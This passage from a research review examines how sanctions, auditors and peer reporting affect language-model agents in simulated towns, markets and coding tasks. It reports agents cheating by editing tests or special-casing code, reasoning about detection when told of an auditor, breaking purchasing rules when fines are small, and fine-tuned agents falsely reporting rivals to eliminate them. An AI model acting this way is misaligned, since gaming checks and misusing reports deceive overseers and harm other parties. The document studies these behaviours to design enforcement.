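In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested punishment in a less structured setting. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town whose ten inhabitants talk, work, vote and make laws. The inhabitants can also punch, intimidate or rob one another and set fire to buildings. They ran all the inhabitants on one Grok model, which they chose because the Grok version of the original town had been extremely violent and lost all its inhabitants within four days.

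The researchers carried out 79 runs in four studies, registered their hypotheses in advance, and published every run. They also designed the software that blocks crimes in these experiments, so they have an interest in showing that blocking works better than punishment.

The first study compared seven arrangements, with three runs of three simulated days each. Without enforcement, the agents committed between 0 and 33 crimes per run, averaging 12.3. Signing and recording every action without doing anything about crimes gave an average of 8.7, but the runs varied too much for this difference to be meaningful. Blocking the four criminal actions prevented every crime, stopping 87 attempts. In the other four arrangements, the software allowed a limited number of crimes, and the agents never exceeded the limit.

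The second study added punishment. A victim or witness could walk to the police station and report a crime, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. In one condition, proof depended on witnesses and succeeded at the rate that police in New South Wales clear up such crimes, for example 30% for a punch. In another condition, the signed record proved every true report. In the third study, agents could file reports from anywhere. The table gives totals across five runs of each condition. "Anchor" is one of the agents.

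| Study and condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study (three days), no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Second study, proof by witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Second study, proof by record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Second study, blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third study (two days), proof by witnesses | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
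| Third study, proof by record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In the second study, crime was higher with punishment than without it. In the third, reports became more common, and crime was lower when proof was certain, but the study had no condition without enforcement. The second study's town without enforcement had 12.7 crimes a day, and the third study's town with certain proof had 11.8, so the improvement over no enforcement may be close to zero.

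Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The sanctioned agent typically offended again within one simulated hour. Eight sanctions were followed by no further crime, but seven of these came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to reoffend. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

The other nine agents may have responded to sanctions. In the second study, their crimes fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 when proof came from witnesses and 9 when it came from records. But the prompts also told agents how likely proof was, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of proof being certain from the effect of telling agents so.

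These sanctions also failed to meet the deterrence condition. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, an agent gained 80 points of Influence from an intimidation, which raised its pay for work, and lost 210 for a proven report. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points with certain proof and 34 with witnesses. To offset the gain, the penalty for a proven report needed to be about 242 points with certain proof and 499 with witnesses. An agent that cared only about Influence would therefore also have kept offending.

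But Influence probably did not matter to Anchor. Its profile includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentions physical confrontations. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty, so a larger penalty might not have changed its behaviour.

The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and combined blocking with punishment, in 20 runs of two days each. When one organisation hosted the system honestly, no crimes occurred. When the host cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents. When the other organisations checked the records themselves, the same cheating failed.

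Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected the victims of the cheating host to stop filing complaints or to strike back, but they did neither. Their complaints rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, although the host had upheld none. No agent proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents, even though the town's rules allowed it. The victims responded as little to the failure of enforcement as Anchor did to being punished.

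### When a fine becomes a price

Agents in the town and the Cournot market experienced sanctions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how agents respond when a sanction is only mentioned. Twelve language models played a company's purchasing assistant and were prompted to be cost-conscious. An employee asked for toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, so breaking a rule that required certification saved $2,400.

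The researchers varied the prompt's description of the rule and its information about enforcement, and repeated each request 25 times. In the small-fine version, an audit was "unlikely but possible" and the fine was $2,400. They estimated the expected fine at $480, a fifth of the saving. In the large-fine version, an audit was "likely" and the fine was $7,200, making the expected fine $5,760.

The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier. Under the strict wording, the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, while under the neutral wording, the prompt mentions only that the state has enacted a regulation covering such purchases.

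| Model | Strict wording, no fine | Strict wording, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

Mentioning a small fine made these models less likely to comply. Under the strict wording, Gemini returned to 100% compliance when the prompt mentioned the large fine. It therefore behaved much as Becker's theory predicts when the prompt mentioned a penalty, but complied as if the rule were a duty when no penalty was mentioned.

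Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which daycare centres introduced a fine for collecting children late and parents then came late more often. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra childcare.

The effect is less general than the paper's summary suggests. Under the strict wording, five of the twelve models complied every time with or without the small fine. Compliance fell by 12 percentage points or less in four others, and by more than 20 points only in Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 and GLM 4.7 Flash. The small-fine version lowered both the size of the fine and the chance of an audit, so a model may have reacted to the amount, or it may have inferred from the rare audits that nobody took the rule seriously.

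The marketplace risks setting a fine that looks reasonable but is too small. If it announced a fine of 40 credits for a false claim that gains 40 credits, and caught 22.5% of such claims, the expected fine would be only 9 credits. For an agent like Gemini, this could be worse than announcing no fine. Okamoto and colleagues suggest leaving the figures out of such models' prompts. An operator can do that, but a marketplace that has to publish its penalties can't.

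Other information in the prompt affected compliance as much as the fines did. With a small fine and the neutral wording, news that the authorities had fined another company raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. An urgent deadline from an employee lowered every model's compliance to 9% or less. Models that had chosen an uncertified supplier often corrected themselves when merely asked to double-check.

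### Coding agents and an auditor

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used theories about human crime to study cheating by AI models. They gave coding agents 20 small tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and said its work would be accepted only if it passed all the tests. The agent could do both only by cheating, either by editing the tests or by adding a special case to its program. In half of the episodes, the prompt added that a human auditor would review every change to the files, but it mentioned no penalty.

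The registered experiment covered five models and 600 episodes. The auditor seemed to reduce cheating, but the effect was too uncertain to count as a finding under the rules the researchers had set in advance. A breakdown by model, with two models added later, shows large differences:

| Model | Cheated without the auditor notice | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
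| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

When DeepSeek and Qwen cheated, they considered the possibility of detection about three times as often with the notice as without it, so they had not simply overlooked the notice. A warning about monitoring can lead an agent to prepare an excuse. In one episode, Qwen edited a test and reasoned that a human auditor would understand why the change was necessary.

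A clearer instruction prevented cheating much better than the auditor did. Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that they could leave the test failing and report the conflict. No model cheated in any of 280 episodes. In the matching episodes without this instruction, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time. The marketplace should therefore check whether its sellers' instructions conflict with its norms before it sets a penalty.

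The study also shows why asking agents about sanctions can't replace testing them. GPT-5.6 never chose an improper shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but it cheated on 86% of the coding tasks. In another part of the study, the researchers asked models to choose between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure made the models less patient, and the effect was 4.5 times as large when they had already answered the question in the same conversation as when the conversation was new. The models seem to have taken the repeated question as a request for a different answer. The notices in the Cournot market may have worked partly in the same way, since they arrived every round.

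### What could reconcile the results

A fine can affect a language model's behaviour during a run only through what the model reads, because it does not change the model's internal settings. In the Cournot market, each firm read about its penalties before every decision. But reading about a sanction isn't enough to change behaviour, since Anchor could read about its sanctions too.

The sanction also has to affect something the agent is trying to achieve. The Cournot firms were prompted to maximise profit, which fines reduced. Anchor was instructed in its profile to create conflict, and sanctions reduced its Influence. The purchasing assistants had to keep costs down, so they could weigh a fine against the saving. For the coding agents, passing all the tests still counted as success with the auditor, but not with the clearer instruction.

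This explanation fits the main results, but none of these experiments tested it by changing the agent's goal while keeping the sanction the same. Hyland-Wood and colleagues could do this by asking Anchor to accumulate Influence instead of causing conflict. In a separate test, they could keep Anchor's original profile and raise the penalty above 242 points. Together, the tests would show whether Anchor offended because of its original profile or because the penalty was too low.

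The choice of model also matters. The auditor's notice more than halved cheating by Kimi K3 but had no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash. However, the model alone does not explain the results. Grok colluded less under fines in the Cournot market, always obeyed the strictly worded purchasing rule, and ignored dozens of sanctions in the role of Anchor. These experiments used different versions of Grok, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports the argument in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that researchers should evaluate a model together with the institution that governs it. The evaluation should also cover the agent's role.

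How people respond to sanctions does not reliably predict how AI agents will respond. In an experiment where group members could pay to punish one another, punishment raised contributions among people but not among the language-model agents in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026).

### What simulations cannot show

Agents in experiments often have simpler goals than deployed agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that is told to "get a good deal" and also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a score. A fine that reduces a Cournot firm's profit counts directly against the firm's goal, but it is much less clear how the same fine would count against this agent's aims.

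The simulations also leave out operators, so they cannot show how operators would respond to sanctions. An operator may correct or replace an agent that costs it money, whereas nobody rewrote Anchor's profile after its tenth sanction. An operator might also tell its agent to avoid detection instead.

Tests in small markets may overstate how much sanctions would help in larger ones, where there may be little collusion to prevent. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents raised prices by 22% in markets with two sellers and 36% with three, but by only 3% with five.

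Most experiments are also short. Yehia and colleagues note that the earlier studies they reviewed did not test what happens to compliance when enforcement stops partway through a simulation. This matters to a marketplace that wants to reduce its audits once sellers behave well.

Simulations still have an important advantage, because researchers can calculate the competitive price in them and compare it with what the agents charge. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out that in a real market nobody knows exactly how demand depends on price, so nobody can measure precisely how much collusion has raised profits.

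False product claims are easier to measure, so the marketplace could run its test on real sellers. It could randomly assign half of the operators to get only notices and the other half to get notices and fines, then examine a random sample of jackets from each group. If 2% of listings are false with notices alone and fines cut this to 1%, the marketplace would need to examine about 2,300 jackets per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 jackets a day across both groups, this would take about 46 days, or longer if the false listings came from only a few operators. The result would reflect the operators' responses as well as the agents', and the marketplace could repeat the test when sellers switch to new models.

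## Choosing between central enforcement and enforcement by peers

So far the marketplace has done all the enforcing itself. Its staff audit listings and its software collects fines. It could instead give this work to a few chosen agents, or let buyers and sellers punish one another. The choice affects what evidence the enforcer has, who pays for enforcement, and how much goes wrong when an enforcer fails.

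A central enforcer is a single authority that judges every case, like the program that fined both firms in the Cournot market. A delegated enforcer is a participant that holds this authority over a limited group or for a limited time, such as an experienced seller that polices all jacket listings. Under peer enforcement, any participant can report or punish any other.

| | Central | Delegated | Peers |
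|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | All records on the platform, but not the products | Close knowledge of one group or product | Whatever each agent meets in its own dealings |
| Who pays | Everybody, through fees | The agent in the role, unless the role is paid | Whoever chooses to punish |
| Effect of failure | Enforcement stops or goes wrong everywhere | It goes wrong in one group until somebody replaces the enforcer | Punishment dies out, or falls on the wrong agents |

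A buyer who wears a jacket in the rain finds out with no extra work whether it is waterproof, which an audit would take fifteen minutes to establish. But one buyer can't tell whether a faulty jacket is an isolated case or part of a pattern across 200 orders. Peers would have to pool their observations to find out, as Testerink's road monitors do, whereas the marketplace already has the order records in one place.

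Central enforcement also has a predictable cost. If an hour of auditing costs 20 credits, auditing a quarter of the daily listings costs 1,250 credits a day, which a fee of 1.25 credits per listing would cover. Every seller has to pay this fee, whereas the main weakness of peer enforcement is that nobody has to contribute to it.

### Why peers leave punishment to others

Suppose a dishonest seller costs each of 20 honest rivals 2 credits in lost sales, and collecting the evidence for a report costs 5 credits. A report would save the rivals 40 credits in total, but the rival that files it would spend 5 credits to save 2. Each rival does better by waiting for another to act, so the cheating continues.

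Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, put the disadvantage into one line. In their model, agents meet in pairs, and each gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats. Plain cooperators never cheat and never punish. Punishers also never cheat, but pay a cost ε to punish each cheat they meet. If a share y of the population cheats, then

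punisher's payoff = plain cooperator's payoff − ε × y.

A punisher therefore never earns more than a cooperator that leaves punishing to others, and it falls furthest behind when cheats are common. When there are no cheats, the two earn the same, so plain cooperators can replace punishers by chance, after which cheating is advantageous again. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, describe this sequence for a related game and call agents that cooperate but never punish "second-order free riders".

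### Punishing those who do not punish

One remedy is to punish agents for failing to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested it with a simulation in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). The basic version, the norms game, has 20 players, each with two traits that range from 0 to 1. Boldness governs how readily a player breaks the norm, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a violation it sees. Each player gets four chances to break the norm, and each chance works as follows:

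1. The player learns the probability S that any given other player would see the violation. It breaks the norm if its boldness is greater than S.
2. A violation earns the violator 3 points and costs every other player 1.
3. Each player that sees the violation decides whether to punish. Punishing costs the violator 9 points and the punisher 2.

Successful players then pass more copies of their traits to the next generation, with occasional random changes.

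A low level of vengefulness is enough to deter violations. If each of the 19 other players has a chance S of seeing the violation, and their average vengefulness is V, the violator's expected penalty is 19 × S × V × 9 = 171 × S × V. This exceeds the gain of 3 once S × V is above about 0.018. When S is 10%, an average vengefulness of 0.18 makes the violation unprofitable. But a player who sees a violation still saves 2 points by not punishing it.

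Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each. Boldness fell at first because enough players punished. Vengefulness then tended to fall too, because punishers lost points, and this let boldness rise again. Some runs ended with bold players and almost no punishment.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing the norm. Players may now also punish anyone they see ignoring a violation, with the same point losses for punisher and punished as before. Ignoring a violation saves 2 points but brings an expected penalty of 18 × S × V × 9 = 162 × S × V, so punishing is the better choice once S × V is above about 0.012. In all five runs of this version, vengefulness ended high and boldness low. The metanorm needs a fairly vengeful population to start with, because otherwise nobody punishes the bystanders either.

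The model also assumes that a single trait governs both kinds of punishment. Without this assumption, the original problem recurs with the punishment of bystanders, since a player could punish violators but ignore bystanders and keep the payoff it would lose by punishing them. An operator could easily program an agent to do this.

In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005), José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt Axelrod's simulation and found its results unreliable. They could get the opposite outcomes if they ran the model for longer, slightly changed some parameters, or replaced some of its arbitrary assumptions. Axelrod's explanation of how a metanorm could support a norm still makes sense, but five short runs are not good evidence that it usually would. A marketplace that copied the idea by fining sellers who didn't report violations would also have to prove that a seller had known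 about the violation, which is harder than proving the violation itself.

### What people do

People often punish even when they gain nothing by it. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed this with a public goods game. Each member of a group of four receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each member, so contributing one leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 better off. In the version with punishment, members then see what the others gave and can spend a token to take three from another member. In the experiment they published in 2002, groups changed after every round, so punishers could not profit if the people they punished contributed more later.

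Without punishment, contributions fell over the rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that final-round contributions in this line of research averaged 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter later ran the game in 16 cities and published the results as *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities, people often punished those who had contributed more than they had, partly in revenge for earlier punishments. Punishment raised cooperation much less in those cities, because contributing did not protect people from punishment.

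It also helps if people know what the punishment is for. *Punish and Voice* describes an experiment in which people could punish, send messages or do both, and concludes that punishment raises cooperation when it comes with a statement of the norm. Peers that can sanction one another should therefore have to state the norm they are enforcing.

### Learning a norm from other agents' punishments

If agents can learn a norm by watching whom others punish, designers don't have to program it in. Researchers at DeepMind and their colleagues studied this around 2020 using reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts with no knowledge of its task and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

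Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, placed such agents in a world with poisonous berries. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents struggled to connect the harm with the berry. When other agents punished anyone who ate the berry, the penalty was immediate, which made it easier to learn to avoid the berry. Adding a ban on a harmless berry helped agents learn faster and more reliably to punish violations and to comply, and improved outcomes in the middle stages of learning. This is probably because a second ban gives agents more violations to punish and more punishments to learn from.

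In that study, the taboo was part of the environment. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) left the content of the norm open. Its agents could punish others nearby by hitting them with a beam. A public record listed every occasion when one agent could have hit another, what the first agent saw at the time, and whether it fired. Each agent used the record to train a classifier to predict whether the group would approve of a given behaviour. The designers also gave agents a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproved of.

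Any small early tendency to punish one behaviour then reinforced itself. In two games that required cooperation, this reduced free-riding and raised the agents' returns. But the process could equally well settle on a norm that was worse for the group than an alternative.

The designers didn't have to list forbidden behaviours, but they still had to specify what counts as a sanction, who can see it, and why agents should care about the group's opinion. In an open system, the marketplace can't build this motive into sellers' agents, so it would have to use fines to give them a reason to read the record.

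These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because a language model can read a list of past sanctions without special training. If the marketplace published each fined listing with the reason, a new seller's agent could infer that "rain-ready" is risky even though no rule mentions the phrase. It would also learn the auditors' mistakes, and might avoid an honest phrase that they keep misreading.

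*In Search of Machine Normativity* lists later studies in which language models settled on shared conventions without central coordination, detected violations, and enforced metanorms. It also repeats Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's argument that punishment can keep almost any behaviour in place, whether or not the behaviour is useful. For example, Calvano and colleagues (2020) let learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market 1,000 times under identical settings. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars, and the level they settled on varied from run to run. Sellers in the marketplace could enforce a price cartel in the same way, so its operator can't assume that peers will enforce the norms it wants.

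### Public goods games with language models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would choose to join a group with sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each chose between two groups and then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Each group multiplied its contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. In the sanctioning group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three. The table compares the models with people in a similar earlier experiment. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

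| Players | Chose the sanctioning group | Average contribution (tokens) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
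| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

All the reasoning models contributed less than the other models, and three of the five set-ups avoided the sanctioning group most of the time. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and its explanation was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

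However, how often a model joined the sanctioning group doesn't explain well how much it contributed. With medium effort, o3-mini always joined the group but gave only about half its tokens, while GPT-4o-mini often stayed out and gave more than GPT-4o. All the models also rewarded more often than they punished, so punishment did little to produce their cooperation. And since each agent chose its own group, the comparison can't show how sanctions would affect an agent that had no choice. Researchers would have to assign models such as o1-mini to the sanctioning group at random to find out.

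The June 2026 study *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* imposed punishment on its players in a ten-round game like Fehr and Gächter's. It tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, with and without a punishment stage. Final contributions were lower with punishment at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

One reason is that the models' contributions did not collapse without punishment. They still gave between 8.0 and 15.6 tokens in the last round, compared with 3.0 for people. Another is that models of three of the six sizes punished generous players more than low contributors. For the smallest of these three, each extra token a player contributed led to about 0.6 more points of punishment. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Revenge doesn't explain the pattern, since players that received more punishment in one round did not punish others noticeably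 more in the next. Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

These results may not carry over to current systems. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and even the largest version in the study is small by current standards. The software also recorded any answer it couldn't parse as no punishment, so the models may have punished more than the figures show.

### Costly punishment and refusing to deal

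Vallinder and Hughes used a different game. In each round, 12 agents form random pairs. One agent in each pair, the donor, gives up some of its resources, and the other receives twice that amount. All the agents gain if they all donate, but no two agents meet twice, so a donor can benefit from donating only if later partners learn about it. After 12 rounds the richer half survive, and six new agents write their strategies after reading those of the survivors. This repeats for ten generations.

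In one version, the donor could also pay to destroy twice that amount of the other agent's resources. The effect depended on the model:

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on average resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Large increase |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large decrease |

The Gemini agents punished so often that they destroyed much of what they had. The Claude agents punished in only about one encounter in 1,700, so if punishment helped them, it was almost entirely as a threat. Punishment may not have caused the increase, though. Without the punishment option, cooperation took hold in three of the five Claude runs, so one or two luckier runs could account for much of it.

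The Claude agents could already punish ungenerous partners by giving them less. The donor loses nothing by refusing to give, which removes the main reason for leaving punishment to others. But refusing can harm the donor's reputation, because an observer can't tell an agent that refuses to help a cheat from one that helps nobody. Vallinder and Hughes report that theorists have found eight kinds of norm that keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad. All eight let an agent refuse a partner with a bad reputation without losing its own good reputation. The marketplace could apply the same principle by leaving refused offers out of its reliability scores when the other party has a record of violations.

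Ng and Shen also tested refusal in their simulated market. When agents could see reputation scores, cut their links to cheats and ask for new trading partners, the average honest agent earned 1,352 points, 12% more than with no mechanism and almost twice as much as when agents paid to punish. When agents could see reputation scores but couldn't cut links, the average honest agent earned 1,105 points, less than with no mechanism. Ng and Shen ran each mechanism once, so only the large gap between refusing and paying to punish is convincing.

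The experiments are more consistent than they first appear. Paying to punish helped people, who stopped contributing without it and mostly punished free riders. It harmed the smaller Qwen models, whose contributions did not collapse without it and which often punished the wrong agents. It also harmed the Gemini agents, which punished too much. A designer should therefore find out how a group of agents behaves without punishment, and whom its members would punish, before letting them punish each other.

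### Giving the job to one agent

If punishing is one agent's job, that agent can't wait for another to do it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in a five-player public goods game. One player, the manager, saw what each player gave, while the others saw only the total. The manager could then spend its own tokens to punish or reward.

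Most of the increase in contributions seems to come from letting players send messages rather than from adding a manager. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases with neither and in all cases with both, but in a separate experiment it contributed in 95% of cases with messages alone. Groups of Qwen Plus contributed in 62% of cases with messages alone and in 56% to 76% with messages and a manager.

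Mixed groups give a cleaner comparison because their members could send messages both with and without an elected manager. With a manager, agents contributed in 99% to 100% of decisions. Without one, that rate fell by only half a percentage point in the group with no Qwen member, but by 9 to 19.5 points in the groups that included Qwen. These rates count any contribution above zero, and each set-up had only five trials, but they suggest that a manager helps quite a lot when some agents do not cooperate on their own, and little when they all do.

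How well delegation works also depends heavily on who holds the role. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free riders less when the free riders offered to pay them. Elections don't reliably remove a poor enforcer either. In the study by Seyedin and colleagues, only 4 of 48 elections in mixed-model groups changed the manager, and single-model groups never changed theirs.

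### When each arrangement fits

Central enforcement suits violations that can be detected only by combining many records, such as collusion, and violations that harm each victim too little to be worth reporting. The marketplace should also handle large fines and suspensions, because peers may choose the wrong targets or punish too harshly.

Delegation is worth considering when cases need specialist knowledge and the centre cannot handle them all. A seller of climbing equipment can judge a safety claim about a harness better than a general auditor. Since elections may not remove a bad enforcer, the role should have a fixed term, and the marketplace should recheck a sample of the enforcer's decisions.

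Peer enforcement works best when the victim notices the violation without extra monitoring and can respond by dealing with someone else. A buyer's agent that receives a leaky jacket can stop buying from that seller without anybody's permission. This protects the buyer immediately, but it deters the seller only if other buyers hear about it.

For most product claims, the marketplace can combine peer and central enforcement by having buyers and rival sellers report false claims, then investigating the reports and issuing fines itself. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, rewarding the agents that punished or rewarded others raised both cooperation and total welfare, while punishing those agents reduced both. Rewarding cooperators that neither punished nor rewarded others had little effect. So the marketplace should pay for useful reports instead of giving every honest seller a bonus. The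 rival in the earlier example spends 5 credits on a report and saves 2 if the report is upheld. If the marketplace upholds 90% of correct reports, a reward of 4 credits for each upheld report makes reporting worthwhile, and a single fine of 188 credits would pay for 47 rewards.

The parties to a deal can also write the norm themselves and leave only enforcement to the centre. In a binding contract, two agents agree on what each will deliver and the penalty for failing, and the platform collects the penalty. Such contracts were among the most effective mechanisms in *CoopEval* (2026), which tested language models in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game. They did less well in Ng and Shen's market, where agents with contracts available completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with no mechanism, and earned slightly less. Negotiating terms for every small exchange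 took too much effort, and agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Contracts therefore seem better suited to an order for 500 jackets than to the sale of one, because a large order justifies the effort of specifying exactly what "waterproof" means.

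## Preventing abuse of the enforcement mechanism

If the marketplace pays for reports and suspends the sellers they name, a seller can gain by reporting an honest competitor. A delegated enforcer can take bribes to overlook violations, and a dishonest seller can try to hide its false claims instead of giving them up. These problems exist only because the marketplace enforces its norms, so the work of preventing them must be subtracted from the specification work that enforcement saves.

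### Agents that reported their competitors

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt let language-model agents report one another in three simulated environments:

- In marketing, each agent advertises a product with one social media post per round. Each of 64 simulated users votes for a favourite post or abstains, and votes are the agent's reward. The norms come from Meta's advertising rules and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
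- In the chatbot contest, agents meet in random pairs and answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- In fishing, agents share a lake of 3,000 fish and can each catch up to 100 per round. The stock grows back, but if it falls below 100, fishing ends for everybody. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

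Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents in the marketing and chatbot environments and 4 to 20 in fishing. An agent could report any other agent and give a reason. In the simplest version, the system immediately removed every reported agent, which then earned nothing more.

Ye and Steinhardt made half of the agents misaligned by fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, all unrelated to the three environments. They trained the other half on good advice and secure code. In further experiments, they used prompts instead of training. The mildest prompt told the agent to win at all costs, a stronger one hinted that enforcement could eliminate rivals, and the most explicit one told the agent to use reports to eliminate them.

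The fine-tuned misaligned agents broke more norms than the other agents. In the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of their reports was also false, although nobody had trained or told them to misuse reporting. One marketing agent reported a direct competitor and reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Because of these false reports, the system removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators.

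In fishing, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everybody, so even a selfish agent benefits most from removing real violators. In marketing, removing any rival frees up votes, whether or not the rival follows the norms. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the fine-tuned agents abused reports strategically. Agents with the mildest prompt were less selective about whom they reported, and in fishing they filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

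The marketplace should consider what a reporter would gain from a false report, and so check reports from rival sellers more carefully. A rival gains from the removal of any competitor, while a buyer who reports a leaky jacket gains little from the removal of an honest seller, though it may want an undeserved refund.

Agents in the chatbot environment seldom filed reports in early trials, so Ye and Steinhardt asked every agent, in an added note, to think about improving its place on the leaderboard and about whether its last opponent deserved a report. Putting these two ideas together probably encouraged abuse. However, the agents trained on good data received the same note and filed few false reports. The main pattern also reappeared with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B.

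### Five ways to handle a report

Removing every reported agent requires no judgement, but it lets any agent eliminate any other by reporting it. Ye and Steinhardt tried four improvements, each meant to fix a weakness in an earlier design.

The first safeguard is to check reports before acting on them. A very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the norms, the reporter's reason and the target's last three rounds of actions. The system removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. This stops many false reports, but every report requires a check, and a false reporter can try again. If the checker wrongly upheld 5% of false reports, independently each time, an agent that falsely reported the same rival in all 15 rounds would have a 54% chance of getting it removed.

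The next version removes the reporter whenever the checker rejects a report. This discourages agents from flooding the system with reports, but it punishes one honest mistake as severely as a campaign of false reports. It also removes honest reporters when the checker wrongly rejects their reports.

Ye and Steinhardt therefore replaced this penalty with a reputation for each reporter. When an agent files a report, the system adds the agent's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and it checks the target only when that score reaches 0.67. Newcomers start with a reputation of 0.67, so one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, while a discredited agent needs support from others or has to report repeatedly. After the check, the system raises or lowers the reputation of every agent that reported the target and resets the suspicion score to zero.

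Honest mistakes now bring only a small penalty, and the system wastes fewer checks on unreliable reporters. But an abuser can make up for its false reports by filing accurate ones, a new weakness that Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. Their final version counters this by penalising each further false report more heavily than the last.

### How reputation falls and recovers

Let v be the number of an agent's reports that the checker has upheld, and f the number it has rejected. With equal weights,

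reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3, or 0.67, because the formula treats it as already having two upheld reports and one rejected report. With escalating weights, the first report it has rejected counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. A newcomer whose first two reports are rejected therefore falls to 2/(3 + 2) = 0.40 with equal weights and 2/(3 + 3 + 6) = 0.17 with escalating weights.

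| Rejected reports | Reputation, equal weights | Reputation, escalating weights | Upheld reports needed to return to 0.67, equal weights | The same, escalating weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
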